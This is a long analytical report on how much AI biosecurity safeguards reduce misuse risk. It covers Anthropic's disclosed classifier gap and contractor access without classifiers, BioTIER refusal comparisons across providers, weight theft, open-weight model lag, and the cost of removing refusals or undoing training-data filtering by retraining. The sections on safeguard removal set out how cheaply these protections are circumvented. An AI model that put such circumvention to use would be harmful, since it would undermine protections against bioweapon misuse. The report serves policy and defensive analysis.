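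A year later, Anthropic disclosed an example in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's blocking classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, which should have caught the failure.

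Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap led to harm, but now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. In a separate incident, some contractors obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

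Ordinary mistakes in running a large company caused these failures, not attackers outwitting a classifier. A refusal benchmark can't detect such mistakes because it tests only the public service. Anthropic at least looked for the problem and disclosed it. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival, which is only weak evidence that rivals have no such gaps.

SecureBio independently assesses OpenAI's safeguards before models are released, most recently for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a pre-release assessment could not have caught the fall in GPT-5.5's refusals between May and July, because it happened after release.

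There is also some evidence from real misuse. Anthropic lists biology among seven areas in which it disrupted harmful activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO, a news outlet, reports that one case involved a request to help make a virus more harmful. Monitoring therefore catches some attempts, but nobody can calculate what share, because a company knows only about the attempts it noticed.

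### The weakest provider

If three companies offer equally capable closed models but only two guard them well, an attacker refused by those two can go to the third, so the good safeguards mostly redirect the attacker.

BioTIER shows that one company's strictness does little to make up for another's leniency. Stricter models mostly refused the same questions as laxer ones, plus some more, so the questions that no model would answer (ten out of 398) were roughly those that the laxest model refused. Somebody who could use all four closed models in the July test would have got answers to about 60% of the dangerous questions, and GPT-5.5 alone answered nearly half. Claude Opus 4.8's 95% refusal rate made no difference to the total, because the other three models were available.

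This is a problem only if the weak provider's model is equally capable. The most permissive model tested on BioTIER answered 379 of the 398 questions, but most of the models that refused least were older, smaller or open-weight, and their answers may have been poor. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* applies the same condition to its warning about permissive open-weight models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model that refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions ranked second of 13, which suggests that strong refusal is still uncommon among newer models.

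A smaller version of the problem can arise within one company. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi observed that Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, and questioned why it had lighter biology classifiers than Fable, the restricted version of Mythos. The narrower classifiers still target novices seeking help with known weapons, so the difference mainly benefits people asking about dual-use research, but help with that research may be what a trained attacker needs.

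Redirection still has some value. Some people will stop looking after a refusal, and a closed provider with poor filters can still keep records, close accounts and comply with a warrant, which nobody can do for a downloaded model. But someone committed enough to do months of laboratory work will probably take the time to compare chatbots.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from improving whichever capable model has the worst safeguards. The public gains little when a company with strong safeguards makes them stricter, and one careless company can undo much of the others' work. In 2025, according to the AI Lab Watch essay, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival went without them. OpenAI's added conditions, including that its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Each clause makes sense for the company that wrote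 it, since its restraint alone would achieve little, but together the clauses could let one bad release lower the standard everywhere. Marshall and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard for what every frontier model refuses.

### Theft of the weights

The window can also end early if someone steals a closed model's weights, because the developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a downloaded copy of an open model. Developers therefore count security among their biological safeguards. For example, *CB Threat Models*, a digest of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, lists controls against weight theft alongside the classifiers.

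If a government steals a model's weights and keeps them to itself, safeguards no longer buy time against that government, but they still do against everyone else. If it sells the weights or stores them carelessly, or if a criminal group publishes them, the capability becomes available to everyone, just as if the developer had released the model. The AI Lab Watch essay therefore warns that security against terrorists is not enough, since they could obtain weights that a more skilled thief took first.

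Using RAND's five-level security scale, the essay considered level 3 appropriate for the models of 2025, because criminals might steal and publish them, and level 5 necessary for real assurance. It rated Google DeepMind at level 2 and guessed that OpenAI was slightly higher. Anthropic claimed protection against organised cybercrime, but its standard did not cover employees who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. The essay's judgements are a year old and came from outside the companies. Anthropic says nobody took any weights in the contractor incident of 2026.

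There is no good estimate of how likely a public leak is, but we can calculate how much different odds would shorten the eighteen-month window in the imaginary timeline. If the chance that somebody steals and publishes the weights is a constant 5% a year, the window shrinks by less than a month on average, to 17.3 months. At 30% a year, the average falls to about 14 months. The danger grows with the number of companies that hold an equally capable model, because a leak from any one of them would end the window.

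### A range for each kind of attacker

The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They give the share of AI's added risk that safeguards remove while no model with the capability has open weights or has leaked.

| Attacker | Every equally capable model is well guarded | One equally capable model is poorly guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 70–90% | 10–40% |
| Trained biologist | 30–60% | 5–20% |
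| Organised group | 15–40% | 0–10% |
| State | 0–10% | 0–5% |

The figure is highest for novices because they need the most help, which gives safeguards the most chances to stop them. The top of their range is 90% partly because the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a broader package of measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, and safeguards alone should not do better than that. The bottom of the range allows for persistent users and for failures like Anthropic's. The figures are lower for trained biologists, who need fewer answers and can often pass a credential check, and for organised groups, which can replace a lost account or steal access.

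The share of the added risk that safeguards remove depends on how that risk is divided among these people. Righetti estimates that most of it comes from people whom AI newly makes capable, few of them trained in laboratory biology. If novices account for 65% of the added risk, trained biologists for 20%, organised groups for 10% and states for 5%, safeguards remove about 50% to 75% of the total when every capable model is well guarded, and about 10% to 30% when at least one is not. These figures would be lower if skilled attackers were the main worry, as most of Transformer's experts thought they were.

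In October 2026 the truth is probably between the two cases. The main American developers all say that they guard their strongest models against biological misuse, but the four that SecureBio tested in July refused between 52% and 95% of its dangerous questions. A fair estimate is that safeguards now remove 25% to 60% of the excess risk, with 40% as a single figure for planning. At 40%, they would remove 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points of excess risk in the middle estimate, preventing about 2,400 expected deaths for each year that the window stays open. The best way to narrow the range would be for vetted testers of differing skill to seek help from every leading model, with monitoring switched on, and for biologists to grade what they obtained.

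## How soon can anyone download an equally capable model?

The estimate that safeguards now remove 25% to 60% of the excess risk holds only until an equally capable open-weight model is available. Recent evidence suggests that open-weight models catch up in roughly three to nine months, depending on the test and the method, well short of the fifteen months in the imaginary timeline. But that evidence covers general ability or hacking skill, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lag for biology.

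### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the scores needed to calculate it. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one number. The closed models below come from OpenAI and Google, and the open-weight ones from the Chinese company Moonshot.

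| Released | Model | Weights | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Closed | 147.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 153.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open | 148.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 lagged by five months.

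The gap is longer when measured from the release of a closed model. Among the open-weight models in the table, Kimi K2.5 was the first to beat o3, nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 was the first to match GPT-5, after more than eight months. The length of the window depends on which level of ability is dangerous. If GPT-5 had only just reached that level, the window would have lasted eight months. If the level had been slightly beyond GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro would have been the first model to reach it, and the window would have lasted five months.

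The scores are also uncertain. In July 2025, just over three months after o3's release, Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.8 to o3's 147.3. If those scores are close enough to count as equal, it took about three months, not nine, for a model as capable as o3 to become downloadable.

Epoch AI's own method is generous to open-weight models in this respect. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To judge significance, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this method, the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, or six months if the open-weight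 model had to have the higher score outright. Epoch AI had reported an average of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The generous method may suit biological misuse, since a model slightly worse than o3 may be about as useful to an attacker. But Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The index also leaves out some of the leading closed developers' best models, which they have not released.

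### One model, several lags

An open-weight model can lag closed models by very different amounts on different tests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several groups, including two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared it with earlier closed models. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). AISI published its results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

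| Comparison | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Four months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | Six months |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under seven months |

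Part of the disagreement arises because developers could have trained for some tests but not others. Z.ai's claim about coding implies that GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.7, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

How far open-weight models lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test a particular hacking skill, while its simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In one 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests, but DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, showed the same pattern. It was five months behind on the short tasks,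 but on the 32-step attack it did worse than a closed model that came out seven months before it and was not a leader in hacking even at release.

Overall, AISI put open-weight models' lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for those of January to September 2025. It warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on a hacking version of the index in October. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, it is unclear whether the gap in hacking has widened since July or only looks wider on Epoch AI's measure.

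### What is known about biology

AISI says of its study that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". One reason to expect biology to differ from hacking is that a computer can't check advice about a failing cell culture as easily as it can check whether a program runs or an attack succeeds. Automatic checking lets a developer give a model unlimited practice at programming and hacking.

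A judgement by thezvi in *On Kimi K3* points the same way. He thinks Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to the models in the first table, is closer to the closed leaders in post-training than in pre-training. Models absorb most of their knowledge in pre-training, and post-training then sharpens their skills and behaviour. If the same is true of open-weight models in general, they may lag further in subjects that depend on rare knowledge, as much of virology does. Nobody seems to have tested this.

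The biology figure people are most likely to quote comes from SecureBio, which wrote in its post on BioTIER that closed models are ahead by "around 4 months". SecureBio cites no biological test for this figure there, and it matches Epoch AI's general average, so it is best read as a general figure too. SecureBio could produce a biology-specific figure, because its Bio Capabilities Index applies Epoch AI's method to biology tests.

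RAND has tested open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in October 2026 that their capabilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models", and that removing their safeguards was cheap. This is the most direct evidence available that open-weight models are only a short time behind frontier models in biology. However, Guerra didn't say how many months behind they are, and an open-weight model can be comparable to a frontier model on today's tests even if it took half a year to catch up.

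GLM-5.2 also scored close behind the closed models on CAISI's science tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8. The best models all score over 90% on this test, so it reveals little about which is ahead. On a harder set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, while three leading closed models scored between 79% and 83%. CAISI's only test devoted to biology measured how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, not whether its answers were correct. It answered far more of them than the American models did.

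Meanwhile, closed models keep improving at biology. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's next flagship model, released in June, scored 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

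For planning, a reasonable estimate is that downloadable models lag by six months in biology, with a range of three to ten. Six months matches both Epoch AI's stricter average and CAISI's overall comparison. The range goes down to three months to allow for RAND's finding and Epoch AI's older average, and up to ten to allow for the longer lags in hacking that AISI measured in 2025 and the nine months it took a downloadable model to match o3's general score.

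In the imaginary timeline, a six-month lag would shorten the window from 18 months to 9 and lengthen the time the public is fully exposed from 12 months to 21. On the middle estimate of risk, safeguards that remove 40% of the risk would prevent about 1,200 expected deaths over a six-month lag.

### What lengthens or shortens the lag

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger one's answers, shortens the lag because copying a skill takes fewer resources than developing it. thezvi considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder suggests distillation may be why the model trails far behind American ones at exploiting software flaws. A distilled model may therefore look closer to the leaders than it is. Distillation may also transfer less skill in biology, since a closed model that refuses dangerous questions provides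 fewer answers to copy. That would be a further benefit of safeguards, but no published experiment seems to have measured this effect.

The lag also depends on whether companies choose to release their weights. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that Alibaba may be moving from open releases to closed ones to make more money. If several leading Chinese developers did the same, the lag could grow a great deal even if their technical abilities stayed the same.

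American export controls on chips leave Chinese companies short of computing power, which slows their work. But according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the same shortage makes open release more attractive, because outside hosting companies then run the model on their own hardware. The controls may therefore delay a dangerous model's development while making its developer more likely to release it openly.

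The United States also has open-weight developers. Its government set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026, but the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, whether American or Chinese (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

The largest downloadable models are far too big to run on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Having to buy such hardware would be a serious obstacle, but attackers can rent it or pay a hosting company. This is cheap. AISI estimated that one long run of its network test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. A host could monitor its customers, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

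Someone who wants to use a model entirely in private has to wait for a smaller one to become good enough. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. That is shorter than the couple of years Toner estimated. Such an attacker may therefore wait some months longer than the lag for open-weight models in general, but probably not years longer.

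Closed developers also supply software that lets a model search the web, run programs and work through long tasks. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Codex, OpenAI's version of this software. Someone who downloads a model has to find or build equivalent tools, and a model with less training in using tools may use them badly. The lack of ready-made tools probably hinders novices seeking advice least, because they mainly need a chat window, and matters more for work that depends on specialised biological software, until free tools are as good. Even AISI, which has the expertise, did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and it says its results probably understate their capabilities slightly.

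### The date on which a dangerous level becomes downloadable

Safeguards on closed models can withhold only the abilities that the best open-weight models lack. If open-weight models lag by six months, the safeguards in force in October 2026 mostly withhold abilities that closed models gained after April. By April 2027, open-weight models would have those abilities too, and the safeguards would instead withhold newer ones.

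The value of that protection depends on when a closed model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a virus. If that happened in the past six months, safeguards are now restricting access to the ability that matters most. If it happened a year ago, people can probably already download a model with that ability, and strict refusals by Claude or ChatGPT do little to limit access. If no model has the ability yet, the period in which safeguards delay access has not begun.

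The evidence fits the first and last of these cases better than the second. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, outscored o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading OpenAI and Google models of June 2025, on Epoch AI's general index. If biology has kept pace with general ability, anyone can now download a model about as good as those that Active Site gave to novices in the summer of 2025, and safeguards on closed models can no longer keep that level of help from attackers. But that help did not enable more novices to complete the core laboratory tasks, so making it freely available may not have added much risk from them.

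The models of 2026 are a bigger concern. SecureBio's biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards removed, gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks". If a comparable open-weight model takes six to nine months to appear, trained attackers will be able to download a model that gives this help between late December 2026 and March 2027. For GPT-5.5, released in April, the same lag gives a range of late October 2026 to January 2027. These dates assume that future lags will resemble past ones, and could be too early given AISI's caution about the jumps of April 2026.

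The date when anyone can download a dangerous model is also a better guide to policy than the lag between closed and open-weight models, because the two can move separately. If closed developers reach a dangerous level in January 2027 instead of July and the lag stays at six months, the public faces the danger six months sooner. If closed developers instead pause for six months while open-weight developers carry on, the lag shrinks, but no attacker gets a dangerous model any earlier, and some may get it later because open-weight developers have less to distil from closed models. A month of lag may also represent more progress than it used to. thezvi puts Kimi K3 at least four months behind, and probably six. He considers that a smaller gap than before, but adds that "the months are denser now".

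Preparing for the date requires advance warning, and developers of open-weight models seldom run the tests that would provide it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, proposes evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the practices checked, and most met none. Z.ai likewise published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, so the public information on both came from government testers and other outsiders after the weights were available. Similar tests for biological capabilities, run on each leading open-weight model and reported as a lag in months, would show how much time is left.

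## Can safeguards built into downloadable models lengthen the window?

The imaginary timeline allowed three months between an open-weight model's release and the removal of its safeguards, which is probably much too long for the open-weight models of 2026. Steph Guerra of RAND called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and said that many capable actors could do it. If removal takes days and open-weight models lag by six months, the window is about six months, not nine.

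Researchers have found that one built-in safeguard, leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, lasts longer than others. In published tests, undoing it still costs no more than a few hundred dollars of computing. Whether it can delay misuse long enough to be useful depends on how that cost grows with model size and on what an attacker needs besides computing.

### Why refusals are easier to remove than ignorance

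Refusal training uses far fewer examples than pretraining, the earlier stage that gives a model most of its knowledge. It changes how the model responds to dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights, so a little retraining is enough to undo it. Unlearning has much the same weakness, since most methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

An attacker may not need to do the retraining. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have already published thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cautions that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and can make them perform worse. These difficulties may protect the largest models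 a little, but the models Guerra's team altered were already comparable to frontier models.

A model trained on filtered data has no hidden knowledge of the removed material to bring out, so anyone who wants to add that knowledge has to collect suitable text and train the model on enough of it. This takes more computing and much more data than reversing a refusal.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

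In the main test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same amount of training text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched the text for terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used in training.

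The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless but related to dangerous work. The filtered models did no better than chance in one format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo their own safeguard by retraining the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The effects of filtering also survived retraining on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model to its business, while the safeguards added later quickly wore off.

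Other results were less encouraging. A filtered model could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it along with a question. The researchers point out that a person who can find the information can also read it without a model's help, but a beginner might still want a model to explain it. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, dealt with this weakness, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack they tried. Teaching the models false biology worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

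Filtering training data may work better against biological misuse than against other kinds. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can be abusive without specialised knowledge.

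### Filtering in 2026

So far, filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data seems to work better in larger models. This matters because filtering would become less useful over time if larger models could work out the missing knowledge from related material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing individual words and phrases about medicine with removing whole documents. When they removed words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better in larger models.

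The factor of 7,000 describes how little knowledge the model contains at release, not its tamper resistance, which is how hard it is to teach the model that knowledge afterwards. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title, since a model can lack a body of knowledge and still learn it easily.

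Filtering also withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers and other legitimate users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) address this by training a model with removable parts, each specialising in one subject, such as virology. A developer could publish the model without its virology part and offer the complete version to vetted scientists. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a part had nearly the same effect as filtering. But when the researchers tested whether the knowledge would return, they retrained the models on only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount in the longest Deep Ignorance test. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge.

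### How expensive would a safeguard have to be?

The essay on tamper resistance mentioned earlier compares the cost of removing a safeguard with an attacker's computing budget, B. If removal costs C today and that cost falls by a factor of g each year, it will be C / g^t after t years. To keep removal beyond the attacker's budget for t years, C must be at least B × g^t.

In the essay's example, the attacker has $10,000 and the goal is three years' protection, during which other people could build defences. The rates come from Epoch AI. Each year, hardware provides about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold, so together they reduce the cost by a factor of 4.2. Some newer estimates put algorithmic progress nearer to sixfold a year, which would make the combined factor 8.4.

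| Yearly fall in cost | Required removal cost today | Multiple of the essay's $200 estimate for Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (hardware only) | $27,000 | 137 |
| 4.2 times | $740,000 | 3,700 |
| 8.4 times | $5.9 million | 30,000 |

Even $200 may be too high an estimate. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $50. The difference seems to depend on whether the running time O'Brien and colleagues reported covers one retraining run or all four. Both figures are for the longest retraining in that study, so a complete recovery might cost more. But even at $200, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for that retraining 50 times over on the day of release.

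The essay applies the same rates to every case, although some fit the protection of a single model and others the protection of a capability. Once a model is public its size is fixed, so retraining it gets cheaper mainly because hardware does, with some help from better retraining methods. The hardware rate therefore describes how long that model stays protected. Most algorithmic progress benefits whoever trains the next model. It weakens the safeguard indirectly, because another developer may soon release a smaller model with the same abilities, which costs less to retrain or has no filter at all. The faster rates are therefore closer to describing how long the capability stays protected, which is what matters for biological misuse because an attacker can use whichever model is easiest.

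### The cost of starting from scratch

Nobody has to spend more on removing a safeguard, however good it is, than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. The essay's example is Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, which has 40 billion parameters and cost an estimated $10 million to train.

If the cost of training an equivalent of Evo 2 falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would drop from $10 million to $100,000 in 3.2 years and to $10,000 in 4.8. The essay gives about four and six years, which is longer than its own rate implies. If the $10 million estimate was right in February 2025, when Evo 2 first appeared, the cost would reach those levels in spring 2028 and at the end of 2029. If the cost fell by a factor of 8.4 each year, it would reach $100,000 in a little over two years and $10,000 in a little over three. With cheaper hardware alone, it would take nearly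 14 years to reach $100,000.

The true ceiling could be lower, because an attacker may need only a small part of what the original model learned. The ceiling is higher for large language models, which cost more to train. If training costs fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, a $100 million model would take 6.4 years to reach $10,000. Today's best safeguard costs so little to remove that it is still far below the ceiling for these models.

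### Does the cost grow with the model?

The Deep Ignorance models were about a hundredth of the size of a large open-weight model, so the cost of removing a filter might be much higher in practice. The essay assumes that it follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost for a model with N parameters. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to restore. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. Taking logarithms gives the k that a safeguard needs:

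k = log(C/C₀) ÷ log(N/N₀)

Consider a model with 700 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model whose filter would cost $200 to undo by the essay's estimate. If the cost of undoing a filter falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, keeping out an attacker with $10,000 for three years requires a filter that costs $740,000 to undo at the start, or 3,700 times $200. The required k is the logarithm of 3,700 divided by the logarithm of 100, or about 1.8, so every tenfold increase in size would have to make the filter about 60 times as expensive to undo. If only hardware improves, a k of about 1.1 is enough. Both values of k rise by 0.3 if the cost for the smaller model is $50 instead of $200.

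When the essay appeared, no measurement of k seemed to have been published, and its author thought k might be below 1 because larger models learn more from each example. Maiwald and colleagues have since provided data from which k can be calculated, though for protein models rather than language models. They trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins, then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. For each size, they recorded how much computing the filtered model needed to match the unfiltered one on one group of viral proteins, measured in exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations).

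| Parameters | Computing needed to recover (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

From the smallest of these models to the largest, k is between about 1.2 and 1.5. Larger models learned faster from each step of retraining, but filtering had set them further back, which more than offset their faster learning. The growth may be slowing, however, since the midpoints of the ranges give a k of about 1.7 from 150 million to 650 million parameters and only about 1.0 from 650 million to 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each size with each filter, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

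If k were 1.3 for language models too, removing the filter from a model with 700 billion parameters would cost between $20,000 and $80,000, depending on whether the starting figure is $50 or $200. If that cost fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would stay above $10,000 for between six and eighteen months. If k were 1.0, the initial cost would be between $5,000 and $20,000, and the protection would last six months at most. These are rough extrapolations from a different type of model, and a model with 700 billion parameters is more than 200 times as large as any in the study. They suggest that filtering a large model might add months to the window, but probably not three years, unless algorithms stop improving or researchers find a much better safeguard.

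### What the price of computing leaves out

Computing may be the smallest part of an attacker's costs. Deep Ignorance suggests that good retraining data could be the main obstacle, and that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. The team that created the biology questions and documents used in that paper reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Even at tens of thousands of dollars, the data would cost at least a hundred times as much as the computing, and better chips alone would not make it cheaper.

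An attacker might manage with something cruder than a research dataset, though, and much of the relevant science is already published. AI may also reduce the labour involved. According to the essay, companies are building AI agents to do machine-learning work, so an attacker's lack of engineering skill is becoming less of a barrier.

The $10,000 budget is also somewhat arbitrary. An attacker has to pay for a laboratory and materials too, and the essay concedes that anyone who can afford those may not be deterred by another $10,000 for computing. If so, even a safeguard that met the essay's target would stop few serious attackers through the added expense alone.

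A filter that costs $50 to undo could still offer real protection against novices, because the difficulty of undoing it may deter them even if the price does not. Many novices in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image, and people like them are unlikely to collect scientific data and retrain a large model. They would also struggle to tell whether the retraining had worked, since a beginner may be unable to distinguish a model that has recovered its knowledge from one that makes up plausible answers.

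That protection would disappear if somebody else restored the knowledge and published the altered model. It therefore depends on the budget of the most capable person willing to share such a model, who may have no interest in an attack. Many people want chatbots that never refuse, so people have made thousands of them. Far fewer want a model with its virology knowledge restored, but a research group might make one for legitimate work and post it online. Websites that host models could refuse to carry such copies, but people could still share them privately.

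It is also unknown how well the tests represent dangerous ability. Multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, while Active Site's participants needed help with failed experiments. A retrained model might score well again without regaining the ability to give that help, in which case circumventing the safeguard actually costs more than $200. The true cost could also be lower, since researchers may not have found the cheapest attack. O'Brien and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well the safeguard works, because a better attack might recover more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing models against realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

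### A guess at the reduction in risk

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that filtering out virology data, or robust unlearning, might reduce the risk from open-weight models by a factor of two or three. He reasoned that would-be attackers would find the models more annoying to use, and that knowledge added at the end of training might work less well than knowledge learned from the start. He made the guess two months before the Deep Ignorance results, and no experiment has tested it directly.

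On the middle estimate of excess risk, a two- to threefold reduction would prevent about 3,000 to 4,000 expected deaths a year. That is more than the 2,400 estimated for safeguards on closed models, and the benefit would continue after the window had closed. But every equally capable open-weight model would need a good filter. A single unfiltered model, or one easily found copy with the filtered knowledge restored, would remove most of the benefit. Greenblatt therefore also asks people who build on filtered models not to put that knowledge back into anything they publish.

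Universal filtering is a long way off. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used in commercial models, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed or how well it had worked. Guerra is unsure whether tamper-resistant safeguards will ever be achieved, while Özcan and colleagues think it far too early to dismiss them. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that built-in safeguards add almost nothing to the window for today's open-weight models. If every leading developer filtered carefully, the safeguards might add a few months against skilled attackers. They might add longer against novices, until someone published a copy with the filtered knowledge restored.

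### Models trained on biological sequences

Some biological models work with protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary language. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins. They are most useful to trained biologists, but language models may reduce the expertise needed to use them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could carry out initial interactions with such tools.

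Most of these models are open, and few have safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that the survey examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. Refusal training is also a poor fit for these models, because the input to a sequence model is a string of letters, not a request in words, and doesn't show what the user intends.

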